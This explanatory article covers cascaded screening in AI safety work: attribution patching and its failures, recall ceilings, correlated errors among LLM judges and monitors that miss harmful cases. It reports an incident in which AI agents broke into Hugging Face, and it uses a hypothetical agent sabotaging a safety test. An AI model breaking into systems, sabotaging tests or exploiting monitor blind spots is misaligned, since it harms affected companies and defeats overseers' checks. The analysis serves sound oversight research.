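# What cheap first-stage screens miss in AI interpretability and safety evaluation

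## What is a cascaded screening pipeline, and where does AI safety work use one?

A cascaded screening pipeline applies a quick test, called the screen, to every item and uses the results to choose the few that receive a slower test, called the close examination. AI safety researchers rely on these pipelines because they can have thousands or billions of items to check, while the methods they trust most handle one item at a time.

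The numbers are easiest to follow in interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. A large language model processes a prompt as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words), which it passes through many layers of simple computing units. A component is any part of the model that a researcher can single out, such as a layer or a neuron, and its activation is the value it computes on a particular prompt. Researchers can use activation patching to test whether a neuron matters for an answer. They replace its activation with the one it has on a different prompt, run the model again and see what changes. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) used prompts such as one that names the city of Barcelona and has the model supply the country, and took the replacement activations from the same prompt with Beijing as the city. If the replacement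 changes the probability of "Spain", the neuron contributed to the answer.

Each replacement takes one run of the model. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron positions in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, because every neuron computes a new value at every token. At a hypothetical ten runs a second, testing them all would take about eight and a half years for a single pair of prompts. The researchers therefore use a faster method, attribution patching, to estimate which neurons are worth testing. It uses the gradient, which gives, for every activation in the network, the rate at which the output would change if that activation changed slightly. Two ordinary runs and one backward pass yield an estimated effect for every neuron, and the researchers then do real patching runs only on the neurons with the largest estimates.

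### What gets screened

Models can be divided into units other than neurons, and neurons may be a poor choice. Kramár and colleagues cite growing evidence that single neurons do not match meaningful concepts and that directions, which are particular combinations of many neurons' activations, are better units. A sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the first one's activations, finds such directions automatically. Each direction it finds is called a latent, and people can often read it as a concept. Researchers who study latents instead of neurons still have a long list of candidates, and testing each one takes a lot of compute.

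Records of AI behaviour can also be too large for people to check in full. In 2026 AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and METR, an independent evaluation group, investigated. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, report that the agents left about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long, and some 1.2 million file fragments. Even at one million tokens per transcript, a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than thirty working years to read them all. METR's small team gave much of the reading to AI models. The cheap test here is a model reading a transcript, and the expensive one is an investigator reading it. The model's reading is cheap only by comparison, since the analysis used roughly $400,000 of computing credits.

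Simpler screens exist for conversations. A post on OpenAI's *Alignment Research Blog* describes LASER, a method that combines logistic classifiers, which are simple statistical models, with reasoning models to pick out the data most worth evaluating. A probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, takes even less compute to run because the model has already computed those activations while answering.

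Developers also test models' behaviour before any transcript has raised concern. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a mixture of fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing. Adversarial auditing is close to red-teaming, in which people or other models deliberately search for inputs that make a model behave badly. When auditors use the results of the fixed tests to decide where to spend their time, the tests and the audit form a cascade, even if nobody planned one.

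There are far fewer whole models to screen, but a full assessment of even one can involve laboratory work. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), every covered model goes through automated "scalable evaluations" before deployment. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for these in advance, which are scores suggesting that a model may have reached a dangerous level of capability in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity or in improving AI itself. The more expensive evaluation is the "deep dive", which can include red-teaming by human experts, wet-lab studies and assessments by third parties. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the scores from the automated evaluations. If they stay below the thresholds, the committee may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend no further action.

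For the model Astra, by contrast, an early assessment suggested that it might reach "Critical", the framework's highest level, in cybersecurity. OpenAI then gathered more evidence and ran additional evaluations. On 1 September 2026, it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model it was placing at that level.

OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the framework, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements, uses the same sequence of automated tests followed by expert evidence. The scope of this second document depends on legal thresholds for training computation, which are a screen that requires no testing.

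### Three designs

Pipelines differ in what they do with an item after scoring it. A filter permanently discards every item that scores below a threshold and passes the rest to the next stage. In a ranking, examiners review the K highest-scoring items in order, where K is the number they have the resources to examine. A two-threshold design uses the score to settle the clear cases at both ends and sends only the items in between to the next stage.

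The filter has the longest history in machine learning, where later researchers trace the cascade to a face detector described in *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (Viola and Jones, 2001). The detector was meant to find faces in photographs quickly enough for live video. It checked many small windows within each image, and almost none of them held a face. One test set had 507 faces among 75 million windows, or about one in 150,000. Running a good classifier on every window would have wasted nearly all of the computation.

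So Viola and Jones put a very crude classifier first. It checked whether the eyes were darker than the cheeks and the bridge of the nose, as they usually are, and took about sixty processor instructions per window. They set its threshold low enough to keep every face in their validation images, which also let through 40% of the windows without a face. Windows that passed went to a slightly more demanding classifier, then to another, through 38 stages in all, and a rejection at any stage was final. The full detector had over 6,000 features, but it checked an average of only ten per window in that test set.

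Viola and Jones acknowledged an earlier face detector by Rowley and colleagues, in which a fast network picked out candidate regions for a slower, more accurate one. They also identified the rate at which the early stages reject real faces as the deciding factor in whether such a scheme works well.

The neuron search is a ranking, since Kramár and colleagues sort the neurons by estimated effect and patch them in that order. In practice, a ranking differs from a filter when the number of interesting items changes. If a new model produces twice as many suspicious transcripts as the last one, a filter with a fixed threshold roughly doubles the examiners' workload. A ranking keeps the workload at K, so the examiners skip some transcripts that they would have examined closely the month before.

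For the two-threshold design the clearest example comes from Google DeepMind. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Write s for the probe's score on a prompt and τ₁ and τ₂ for the lower and upper thresholds. The rule is then:

- if s ≤ τ₁, treat the prompt as harmless;
- if s ≥ τ₂, treat it as an attack;
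- if s lies between them, ask a large language model to decide.

Moving the thresholds apart sends more prompts to the large model, which uses more compute. One such cascade, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as its second stage, had a lower test error than Flash alone and used roughly one-fiftieth of the compute. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the gain in accuracy is uncertain, but the compute saving is so large that this uncertainty doesn't matter.

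### Recall, and the errors nobody sees

Suppose a team has 10,000 transcripts, of which 100 contain something that truly matters, and can afford to examine 500. The screen picks out 500, with these results:

| | Sent on | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matters | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Does not matter | 420 | 9,480 | 9,900 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of relevant items that the screen catches, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The 20 it rejected are false negatives, and the false-negative rate is one minus recall, or 20%. The 420 harmless transcripts it sent on are false positives. They make up 4.2% of all harmless transcripts but 84% of what the examiners have to read, which is normal when what they are looking for is rare.

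Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. The screen classified 95.6% of the transcripts correctly, but a screen that rejected every transcript would have been 99% accurate with a recall of zero.

The team in the example sees only part of the table. After examining the 500 transcripts that passed the screen, it knows that 80 mattered and 420 did not. Those 420 false positives took time to examine, but the team has found all of them. It has no way to find the false negatives, because the pipeline never closely examines the 9,500 transcripts that the screen rejected. Recall depends on that missing number, since it equals 80 divided by the sum of 80 and the number of false negatives. As far as the team can tell from its own results, there could be anywhere from 0 to 9,500 false negatives, so recall could be anywhere from 100% to less than 1%.

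Kramár and colleagues found the same asymmetry with neurons. False positives were not a major problem because patching reveals them, but ruling out false negatives would have meant patching every neuron, which they had built the screen to avoid. The asymmetry also affects which figures teams watch. A team can easily track the share of flagged transcripts that turn out to matter (16% in the example), and can usually improve it by raising the threshold. Raising the threshold can only lower recall or leave it unchanged, and the team has no figure that would show a drop.

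The split between visible and hidden errors is imperfect, partly because the second stage also makes mistakes. In the Gemini tests, Kramár and colleagues found that Flash missed about 9% of short attack prompts and 14% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation. When the second stage wrongly clears an item that the screen flagged, the item is recorded as a false positive of the screen. A two-threshold design also hides some real false positives, because the second stage doesn't examine items above the upper threshold either. These are still more likely to be discovered than false negatives, because a user may well complain when the system blocks a harmless request but won't complain when a harmful one gets through.

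A team needs information from outside the pipeline to learn about false negatives. Viola and Jones had labelled photographs, and anyone can count the faces in a picture and compare the count with what the detector found. Safety researchers seldom have an equivalent, because reliable labels take so much work to obtain. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a partial substitute, expert-led deep dives intended to make sure that the automated evaluations measure the right things. These can reveal a missed capability only if some of them are done on models that scored below the thresholds.

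Otherwise, the information may come from an incident. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not running its new monitoring, a set of classifiers that read a model's activations, on the model that broke into Hugging Face. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, said this was because OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. The estimate was apparently a judgement rather than a test with a score and a threshold, so it is only a loose example of a screen, but it had the same effect of exempting the model from closer examination. OpenAI has since made the monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which adds roughly 20% to the computation they require.

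## How much can a cheap first stage lose?

The most that a filter can find is what its screen lets through. Let r₁ be the screen's recall, and let r₂ be the share of the relevant items it forwards that the close examination then recognises. An item has to get through both stages to count as a finding, so the recall of the whole pipeline is

R = r₁ × r₂

Since r₂ cannot exceed 1, the pipeline's recall R cannot exceed the screen's recall r₁. *LUCid* (2026) derives the same bound for AI systems that search a user's past sessions, using the fact that the final selection is always a subset of what the first stage retrieved.

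Suppose a team has 10,000 transcripts, of which 20 matter, and can examine only 200. The screen forwards 16 of the 20, along with 184 harmless ones. This is much better than random selection, which would include fewer than one of the 20 on average. If the examiners recognise 14 of the 16, pipeline recall is 0.80 × 0.875, or 70%. Examiners who never made a mistake would raise it only to 80%, because the screen left the other four among the 9,800 transcripts that nobody examines.

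*Enrich-Retrieve-Rank* (2026) reports success rates for both stages of a system that matches each query to the right entry in a large registry of capabilities. The first stage included the right entry among its 15 candidates for about 56% of queries. When it did, the second stage ranked that entry first about 70% of the time, and multiplying the two rates gives an overall success rate of 39%. A perfect second stage would raise the overall rate to 56%, while a perfect first stage would raise it to 70% if the second stage's rate stayed the same.

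Teams can miss the ceiling if they test only the second stage. Some researchers evaluate shopping and film recommenders by giving a language model a list to which they have already added the right answer, so r₁ is 100% by construction. *The Recall Ceiling of LLM Recommendation Reranking* (Wang, 2026) compared such lists with lists from a real first stage. On three Amazon datasets, the model's score was 92–95% lower with the real lists. Across eight datasets, real first stages caught only 2–19% of the relevant items in their top 100. A safety team that tests its examiners on known bad transcripts is likewise measuring only r₂.

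Wang also points out that the ceiling depends on what the second stage examines, which can be less than what the screen sends. If the examiners in the example read only 120 of their 200 transcripts, they also miss any that matter among the other 80. Results can also fall far below the ceiling. On the one Amazon dataset with enough data to tell, every second stage Wang tried achieved less than 16% of the score its ceiling allowed.

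### What one screen threw away

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *WebOverlay*, measured the ceiling directly. They work at Google and wanted to find overlays, such as cookie banners, that hide the content of web pages. They had an accurate but fairly expensive model for this, and they tested whether a cheaper detector could go in front of it. Their test set had 2,364 pages, and human reviewers had marked 420 of them as containing an overlay. Raising the detector's threshold step by step gave these results:

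| Pages sent on | Overlays kept |
|---|---|
| 98.9% | 100.0% |
| 88.6% | 95.0% |
| 74.7% | 86.4% |
| 62.6% | 79.0% |
| 46.7% | 69.0% |
| 36.4% | 60.2% |

When the first stage roughly halved the second stage's load, it discarded 130 of the 420 overlays, or about a third. To keep 95% of the overlays, it had to forward almost nine pages in ten, which reduces the load very little. Huang and colleagues present this as a negative result. They recommend running the accurate model on every page when a missed overlay would do damage, and using the cascade only when traffic peaks.

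The result comes from web-page analysis, and the size of the loss shouldn't be carried over to AI safety. The screen was an existing detector that ranked pages poorly, and overlays appeared on about 18% of pages, whereas safety teams usually look for something much rarer. A screen that ranks well can reduce the second stage's load while missing far fewer cases. The second stage's quality did not affect any number in the table, and that finding does carry over to AI safety.

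### Why a stricter screen can look better

Go back to the 20 transcripts that matter, assume perfect examiners, and let the team raise its threshold twice:

| Sent on | Of these, matter | Share confirmed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 16 | 8% | 80% |
| 50 | 12 | 24% | 60% |
| 10 | 6 | 60% | 30% |

The team sees every column except the last. Its workload has fallen by 95%, and examiners now find a real problem in most of the transcripts they open, up from one in twelve. The only bad sign the team can see is that findings have dropped from 16 to 6, and it may attribute that to the model behaving better.

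In a real example from the overlay study, Huang and colleagues wrote three sets of rules, of increasing strictness, for spotting overlays from a page's code. With the two looser sets, 20–22% of flagged pages really had an overlay, compared with 33% for the strictest set. But the looser sets caught 97–98% of all overlays and the strictest caught 67%, so the number missed rose from around ten to 140. The strictest set still scored higher on F1, a standard score that combines the two measures, at 44% against roughly 35%. The looser sets would have saved little work, though, because they flagged about four pages in five or more.

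### When both stages miss the same cases

The second stage's recall on what it receives depends on which items the screen has already removed. Suppose that the screen catches 16 of the 20 transcripts and that the examiners, if they read all 20, would also catch 16. The pipeline's recall still depends on how the two sets of misses overlap:

| Misses of the two stages | Pipeline recall | With perfect examiners |
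|---|---|---|
| The same four | 80% | 80% |
| Unrelated | 64% on average | 80% |
| No overlap | 60% | 80% |

A two-stage pipeline's recall is at most the lower of the two stages' separate recalls, and at least their sum minus one, or zero if that is negative. For example, the accurate overlay model catches 86.9% of overlays when it sees every page. In the cascade whose first stage keeps 69.0% of overlays, it would find between 56% and 69% of them.

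When both stages miss the same four transcripts, the pipeline has the highest recall of the three cases, and replacing the examiners would not improve it. The screen doesn't lower recall either, because the same examiners would have missed those four even if they had read everything. But nothing in the pipeline reveals these misses, and the examiners' agreement with the screen makes the results look more complete than they are.

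The screen does the most damage when the examiners would have recognised all four of the transcripts it missed. If the examiners are specialists who recognise only four of the 20, and the screen rejects exactly those four, the pipeline finds nothing, even though the screen's recall is still 80%. This is why Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2021), in *On component interactions in two-stage recommender systems*, warn against predicting a pipeline's performance from each stage's performance alone.

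According to *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2016), two medical tests tend to miss the same patients when both detect severe cases more easily than mild ones, or when both rely on similar biology. They tend to miss different patients when each test picks up a different subgroup.

In AI work, both stages are often language models, and the evidence suggests that they miss many of the same things. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared Jev, a cheap classifier that grades text against a list of criteria, with three language models that cost 29 to 325 times as much in the main test. On 84 of Jev's most confident wrong verdicts, the language models repeated its answer 96% of the time, against about 50% if the errors had been independent. A cascade that accepts Jev's confident verdicts would keep these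 errors, but sending them to the language models would have corrected almost none. Some may not be errors, since the human graders had often disagreed on the same items, but the language models also repeated Jev's answers where the graders had been unanimous.

Choosing models from different companies may not help much. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), Hossain, Yousefi and Lim had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes grow more alike as models become more capable.

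Hossain and colleagues measured an average correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of frontier models and those of small open-weight models. This independence is useful in a panel of judges who vote, but it is a drawback when a small model screens items for a frontier model, because the frontier model might well have caught most of what the screen wrongly rejects. Teams that screen this way have the most to gain from a looser threshold.

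### The exception: a screen that can also accept

The comparison with the expensive stage changes in a two-threshold design, where the screen also accepts the highest-scoring items outright. If it accepts a share a of the items that matter and sends on a share m, pipeline recall becomes

R = a + m × r₂

The screen still discards items below the lower threshold, so R cannot exceed a + m. But R can now be higher than if the second stage were applied to every item, because the screen may accept cases the second stage would have missed.

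Suppose the screen accepts 6 of the 20 transcripts, sends 12 to the examiners and rejects 2. If the examiners read all 20, they would catch 3 of the 6, 11 of the 12 and 1 of the 2, for a recall of 75%. The cascade finds 6 + 11 = 17, or 85%. It gains three transcripts that the examiners would have missed and loses one that they would have caught. The Gemini cascade of Kramár and colleagues seems to be an example, because it had a lower test error than its large model alone.

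The gain depends on the two stages making errors on different items, so correlated errors are a problem here too. When Rao and Callison-Burch put Jev in front of the same three language models, the best cascade beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points in any test condition, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight. Using more expensive versions of the language models didn't help, as the gain over the best single judge at either price level was at most 1.7 points. The cascades did cut costs, often by more than half.

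Deciding which items to send on also requires knowing something about the second stage. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) proved in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* that the best rule sends an item on only if the second stage's chance of being right exceeds the first stage's by more than the penalty for using the second stage. Most cascades use only the first stage's confidence, which works well if the second stage is about equally reliable on everything. If the second stage is reliable only on certain kinds of items, the cascade may send it hard cases on which it does even worse than the first stage, and keep back cases it would have got right.

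### When one miss outweighs the rest

So far, every item that matters has counted equally. Suppose instead that 19 of the 20 transcripts show minor breaches of instructions and one shows an agent sabotaging a safety test, which the team considers 100 times as serious. Harm-weighted recall is the total weight of the items caught divided by the total weight of all the items that matter, which is 119 here.

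- Screen A misses four minor breaches. Its harm-weighted recall is 115/119, or 97%.
- Screen B misses three minor breaches and the sabotage. Its harm-weighted recall is 16/119, or 13%.

Both screens have an average recall of 80%. The ceiling also applies to the weighted figure, so no examiner working after Screen B can raise that figure above 13%.

The weights are a judgement, and changing them changes the result. Ferzana (2026), in *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction*, gives a robot's detour a weight of 1, a near-miss 5 and a collision 25. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a test of medical advice, weights mild, moderate and severe harms 1, 8 and 24. If the sabotage had a weight of 25, Screen B would score 36% instead of 13%. That is still far below Screen A's 91%, so the choice between them doesn't depend on the exact weight.

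A screen with high average recall can easily miss many of the worst cases if they are also the hardest to spot. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) found that every monitor tested caught harmful requests the model would refuse anyway 1.1 to 6.4 times as often as harmful requests it would answer. A miss matters only when the model answers, so average recall overstates the protection these monitors give.

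Estimating harm-weighted recall requires examples of the worst harms, which may be too rare to appear in a test. Ferzana simulated 2,000 robot journeys and recorded no collisions, so the first results for "high-severity" failures were based entirely on near-misses. Measuring how many collisions the classifier would catch required a separate set of 600 journeys, 108 of which ended in contact.

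## Which model components do gradient-based screens miss?

Gradient-based screens miss components whose effect is much larger than their gradient implies. The gradient measures how the output responds to a tiny change in an activation, whereas activation patching replaces the activation with its value on another prompt. If the output barely responds to a tiny change but responds strongly to the full replacement, the component gets a score near zero and researchers never patch it.

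### The exact test and the estimate

Activation patching needs a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour, and a reference prompt, which supplies the replacement activations. It also needs a number L that measures the behaviour. In their 2024 work on attribution patching, Kramár and colleagues used the negative log-probability of the correct next token, which rises as the model becomes less likely to give the right answer. Write a for a component's activation on the clean prompt and a′ for its activation on the reference prompt. The component's effect is

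I = L(clean run with a replaced by a′) − L(clean run)

and its importance is the size of I, whatever the sign. Testing N components on P pairs of prompts takes N × P runs of the model.

Attribution patching, which the researcher Neel Nanda described in 2022, replaces this with a straight-line estimate:

Î = (a′ − a) × ∂L/∂a

Here ∂L/∂a is the gradient of L on the clean prompt. If the activation is a list of numbers, the formula multiplies each entry's change by that entry's gradient and adds up the products. One forward pass on each prompt gives every a and a′, and one backward pass gives every gradient, so each pair of prompts takes three passes, however many components there are.

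A poor choice of L can make the estimate useless. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) gives the example of KL divergence, a common measure of how far the patched model's predictions are from the original ones. KL divergence is zero when the predictions are unchanged and can never be negative, so the unpatched model is at a minimum, where every gradient is zero and the screen would give every component a score of zero. Researchers can avoid this by using another measure, such as the difference in score between two candidate answers.

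Even with a suitable measure, individual estimates can be rough. Syed and colleagues scored the connections between components in a small model that completes Python documentation, and compared the scores with real patching results. The match was weak (R² = 0.27, where 1 is a perfect linear fit), and the scores were about twice as large as the real effects. Still, on two of three tasks, ranking connections by score was better than ACDC, a much slower method based on real patching, at recovering the connections that earlier researchers had identified. Running the screen first and then ACDC on the remaining connections improved on the screen alone. A screen can thus be useful despite large errors, as long as they don't push important components to the bottom of the list.

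### Saturated attention

Kramár and colleagues found two kinds of error that make gradient-based screens underrate important components. The more common one in their attention tests comes from saturated attention. An attention head computes a query for the current token and a key for each token it can attend to. Each query-key pair gives a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to one. Attention is saturated when one token's score is so far above the others that its weight is close to one and hardly moves when the score changes a little.

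When only one token's key changes, its attention weight follows the S-shaped curve σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the token's score relative to the rest. Suppose z is 6 on the clean prompt and −2 on the reference prompt, and L rises by 1 for each unit of attention weight the token loses.

- Real effect: the weight falls from σ(6) = 0.998 to σ(−2) = 0.119, so L rises by 0.88.
- Estimate: the slope of the curve at z = 6 is only 0.0025. Multiplied by the change of 8 in z, it predicts a rise of 0.02.

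The estimate is about 45 times too small. Patching this key would remove most of the head's attention to the token, but the screen would rank it among components that have almost no effect.

The repair recomputes the softmax exactly and uses the linear approximation only for the rest of the model. For each query and key, it finds the attention weights that patching would produce, subtracts the clean weights, and multiplies the difference by the gradient with respect to the weights. In the example this gives 0.88 × 1, which is correct. In a real model, multiplying by the gradient is still approximate because the layers after the attention weights are also nonlinear. The repair takes less compute than two extra forward passes for all queries and keys together.

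### Effects that cancel

A component can affect the output directly and through later layers that use its activation. If these two effects are large and nearly cancel, a modest error in estimating either one can make the total effect appear to be near zero.

Suppose a neuron's direct effect is +1.00 and its indirect effect is −0.90, so its total effect is +0.10. The gradient estimate is correct for the direct effect but overstates the indirect effect by 10%, at −0.99, because the later layers are nonlinear. The estimated total is therefore +0.01, a tenth of the real value.

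The repair, called GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer. It then adds up the absolute values of the estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one. Suppose the model has 12 layers and the neuron's whole indirect effect runs through layer 8. Blocking layer 8 leaves only the direct effect, which gives 1.00. Blocking the neuron's own layer gives 0, and each of the other ten passes gives 0.01 as before. The result is (1.00 + 0.10)/11 = 0.10. The neuron's score is now ten times higher, though its exact match with the real effect is a coincidence of these numbers.

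GradDrop takes one extra backward pass per layer, or about half that if the software reuses intermediate results. It helps less when researchers average over many prompts, because if a neuron's effects cancel on one prompt, they usually don't cancel on another. The evidence that cancellation caused the observed misses is incomplete. Of the three neurons that GradDrop helped most in one test, two had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, which is consistent with cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes.

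### How many components the 2024 study missed

Kramár and colleagues called the method with both repairs AtP\* and tested it on Pythia, a family of open language models, using sizes from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Some tests examined neurons and others examined the queries, keys, values and outputs of attention heads, counting each one separately at every token. Besides the Barcelona prompt, they used a sentence in which the model must predict who received a drink, a pair of unrelated text fragments, and two sets of 100 and 120 prompt pairs.

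Their main measure was the cost of verified recall, which is the number of forward passes needed to compute the estimates and then patch components in ranked order until the K most important have all been found. Suppose the five most important neurons have estimated ranks of 1, 2, 3, 6 and 40. Finding all five takes 40 patching runs, while a perfect ranking would take five. The first four take only six runs, so the neuron ranked 40th accounts for the other 34.

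Attribution patching needed less compute on this measure than every alternative the researchers tried, including patching components in blocks, and AtP\* usually improved on it. Both methods were only somewhat less effective on the unrelated text fragments. The researchers also calculated the compute needed to find 90% of the top components in the 12-billion-parameter model for the Barcelona and drink sentences. They compared this with the compute needed to find all of them and concluded that the remaining misses were a small minority of components.

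That conclusion is about how many components the screen misses, but a missed component can still be essential to explaining the behaviour. It also comes from short, tidy prompts. When the researchers reversed the procedure on the drink task, inserting clean activations into a run on the reference prompt, AtP\* did notably worse, and they could not satisfactorily explain why.

### A bound on the largest miss

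AtP\* can still miss components, so Kramár and colleagues added a diagnostic for those outside the top K. It patches these components together in large random subsets. It then estimates each component's effect as the difference between the average effect of the subsets that contain it and the average effect of those that don't.

Suppose a team has 100,000 rejected neurons and patches 2,000 random subsets, each holding about 1% of them, so each neuron is in about 20 subsets. If the subsets containing a given neuron change L by 0.31 on average and the rest change it by 0.30, the neuron's estimated effect is 0.01. With a standard error of 0.02, the team can be 99% confident that the effect is below about 0.06. The bound for the whole rejected set is the highest of these individual bounds. This method takes 2,000 runs instead of the 100,000 needed to patch every neuron separately.

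In one test on a single pair of prompts, the bound reached the size of the largest real miss fairly early. In another, averaged over many prompts, there was no large miss, and the bound kept falling with more runs. The method assumes that the effect of patching a subset is roughly the sum of its members' separate effects. When components interact, the error in each one's estimate grows with the size of the subsets, so the researchers kept each subset to 1–3% of the components.

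The bound also applies only to the effect of patching a component alone. Some components matter only jointly, for example when one takes over after another is removed. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) reports this kind of compensation within attention on every input tested.

### Errors from further down the network

The two repairs deal with particular causes of error. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, looked for the main cause in general. Write δ for the change a′ − a. The real effect can be split into three parts:

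I = Î + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

The matrix H, called the Hessian, describes how the gradient changes as the activation changes. The middle term therefore measures how much the output curves along the path from a to a′, and it accounts for most of the error when δ is not too large.

The curvature could come from the component itself, since a neuron applies a nonlinear function to its input, or from everything the signal passes through afterwards. Zhang and Wang compared the two in three model families. The whole network's curvature was 2 to 66 times the component's own, and the correlation between them was only 0.04. Correcting the estimates with the component's own curvature produced errors above 750%, worse than with no correction. So a researcher can't tell which estimates to trust by looking at the component alone.

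Calculating the full Hessian would take far too much compute, but the middle term needs only the product Hδ, which takes one more backward pass. On Pythia-410M, this correction reduced the typical error from 4.4% to 1.0% for attention heads and from 35.2% to 11.7% for neurons. The corresponding errors for AtP\* were 2.9% and 33.8%.

The comparison is weaker evidence against AtP\* than it appears. No official code was available, so Zhang and Wang wrote their own version. They describe GradDrop as suppressing gradients from components whose "activation region" changes, whereas the original blocks each layer in turn. They also patched the outputs of attention heads, while the softmax repair was designed for queries and keys. The test therefore shows that AtP\* leaves most of the downstream error in place, but it provides little evidence about how well AtP\* handles saturated attention.

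### Flagging estimates that may be wrong

The same term provides a warning sign. Zhang and Wang define a reliability score as the size of the correction relative to the estimate:

R̃ = |½ δᵀHδ| / |Î|

A high score means that the estimate is unreliable, despite the score's name. If R̃ is 0.05, the correction would change the estimate by 5%, and if it is 1, the correction is as large as the estimate. The denominator makes the score useful for finding false negatives, because a component with a small estimate and a large correction gets a high score. A component can also get a high score when both are negligible.

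In the saturated-attention example, the estimate is 0.020 and the correction is 0.079, so R̃ is about 4, which flags the key. The corrected estimate of 0.098 is closer to the real effect of 0.88, but still only about a ninth of it. One correction isn't enough because the curve's second derivative is also close to zero at z = 6. The multi-step version divides the path into equal parts and calculates a new gradient and correction at the start of each. With five steps it gives 0.92, within 5% of the real effect.

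The full procedure, which the researchers call Screen–Flag–Fix, has three stages:

1. Run attribution patching on every component.
2. Flag those with a reliability score above a threshold, such as 0.3.
3. Correct only the flagged estimates, in one step or several.

Zhang and Wang tested the flags on 3,600 estimates from Pythia-410M, counting an estimate as bad if it was wrong by more than half. A threshold of 0.3 flagged 1,440 estimates (40%), of which about 520 (36%) were bad. It caught 89% of the bad estimates and missed about 60. The missed estimates do not necessarily involve important components, since an estimate can be wrong by more than half when the effect is tiny.

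On GPT-2, an older and smaller model, they report that correcting only the flagged components gave 97% of the benefit with 28% of the computation. It's unclear how much of that saving a team would get in practice. The numerator of the reliability score is the one-step correction, so a team that has calculated the score for every component has already computed that correction and could apply it everywhere. Flagging saves work when the third stage takes more computation, as with the multi-step correction or actual patching.

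The correction can raise the rank of a component that attribution patching underestimates, as it did for one attention head in GPT-2. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Head 11 in layer 4, which detects repeated words, had the seventh-largest real effect of the model's 144 heads, at 0.765. Attribution patching estimated its effect at 0.174 and ranked it 27th, so a team that patched only the top 20 heads would have missed it. The head's reliability score was 1.32, well above the threshold, and the one-step correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th.

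### Where the correction helps less

The typical error for all components hides larger errors in the most important ones. Zhang and Wang also measured the average error on the five components with the largest real effects, as a percentage of the range of real effects. "Names" is the Mary and John task and "facts" is the completion of factual statements:

| Model and task | Plain estimate | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
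|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

On Pythia-410M, the activations changed so much that the one-step correction overshot and doubled the error. Taking more steps fixed this. On factual statements, however, even five steps left errors of 40% or more, and the larger Gemma model gained almost nothing from the extra steps. For those tasks, the researchers had replaced one word with a random one, which is a cruder change than swapping two names and may push activations further from their usual values.

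These errors cost the screen many of the components it is meant to find. Zhang and Wang report what share of the ten most important heads were also in the top ten according to attribution patching. "Years" is a task in which the model must say that a war ended later than it began:

| Model | Names | Years | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 93% | 50% | – |
| Pythia-410M | 70% | 62% | 30% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 88% | – | 49% |
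| Llama-3.1-8B | 86% | – | 40% |

In the worst case, a team that patched ten heads would find only three of the ten that matter most. This is a higher miss rate than a "small minority" because the studies counted misses differently. Kramár and colleagues kept adding patching runs until they found the missing components, whereas the table allows only ten runs for ten heads. They also used smaller units, which tend to behave more linearly. For latents in GPT-2, Zhang and Wang found a correlation above 0.999 between the gradient estimates and the real effects, so the estimates are much more reliable for latents than for whole heads.

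The multi-step correction improved the search, but sometimes only slightly. On the years task, it raised the share of the top five heads found in GPT-2 from 70% to 83%, and the share of the top 20 from 49% to 54%. In Pythia-410M, the share of the top 20 rose from 50% to 51%.

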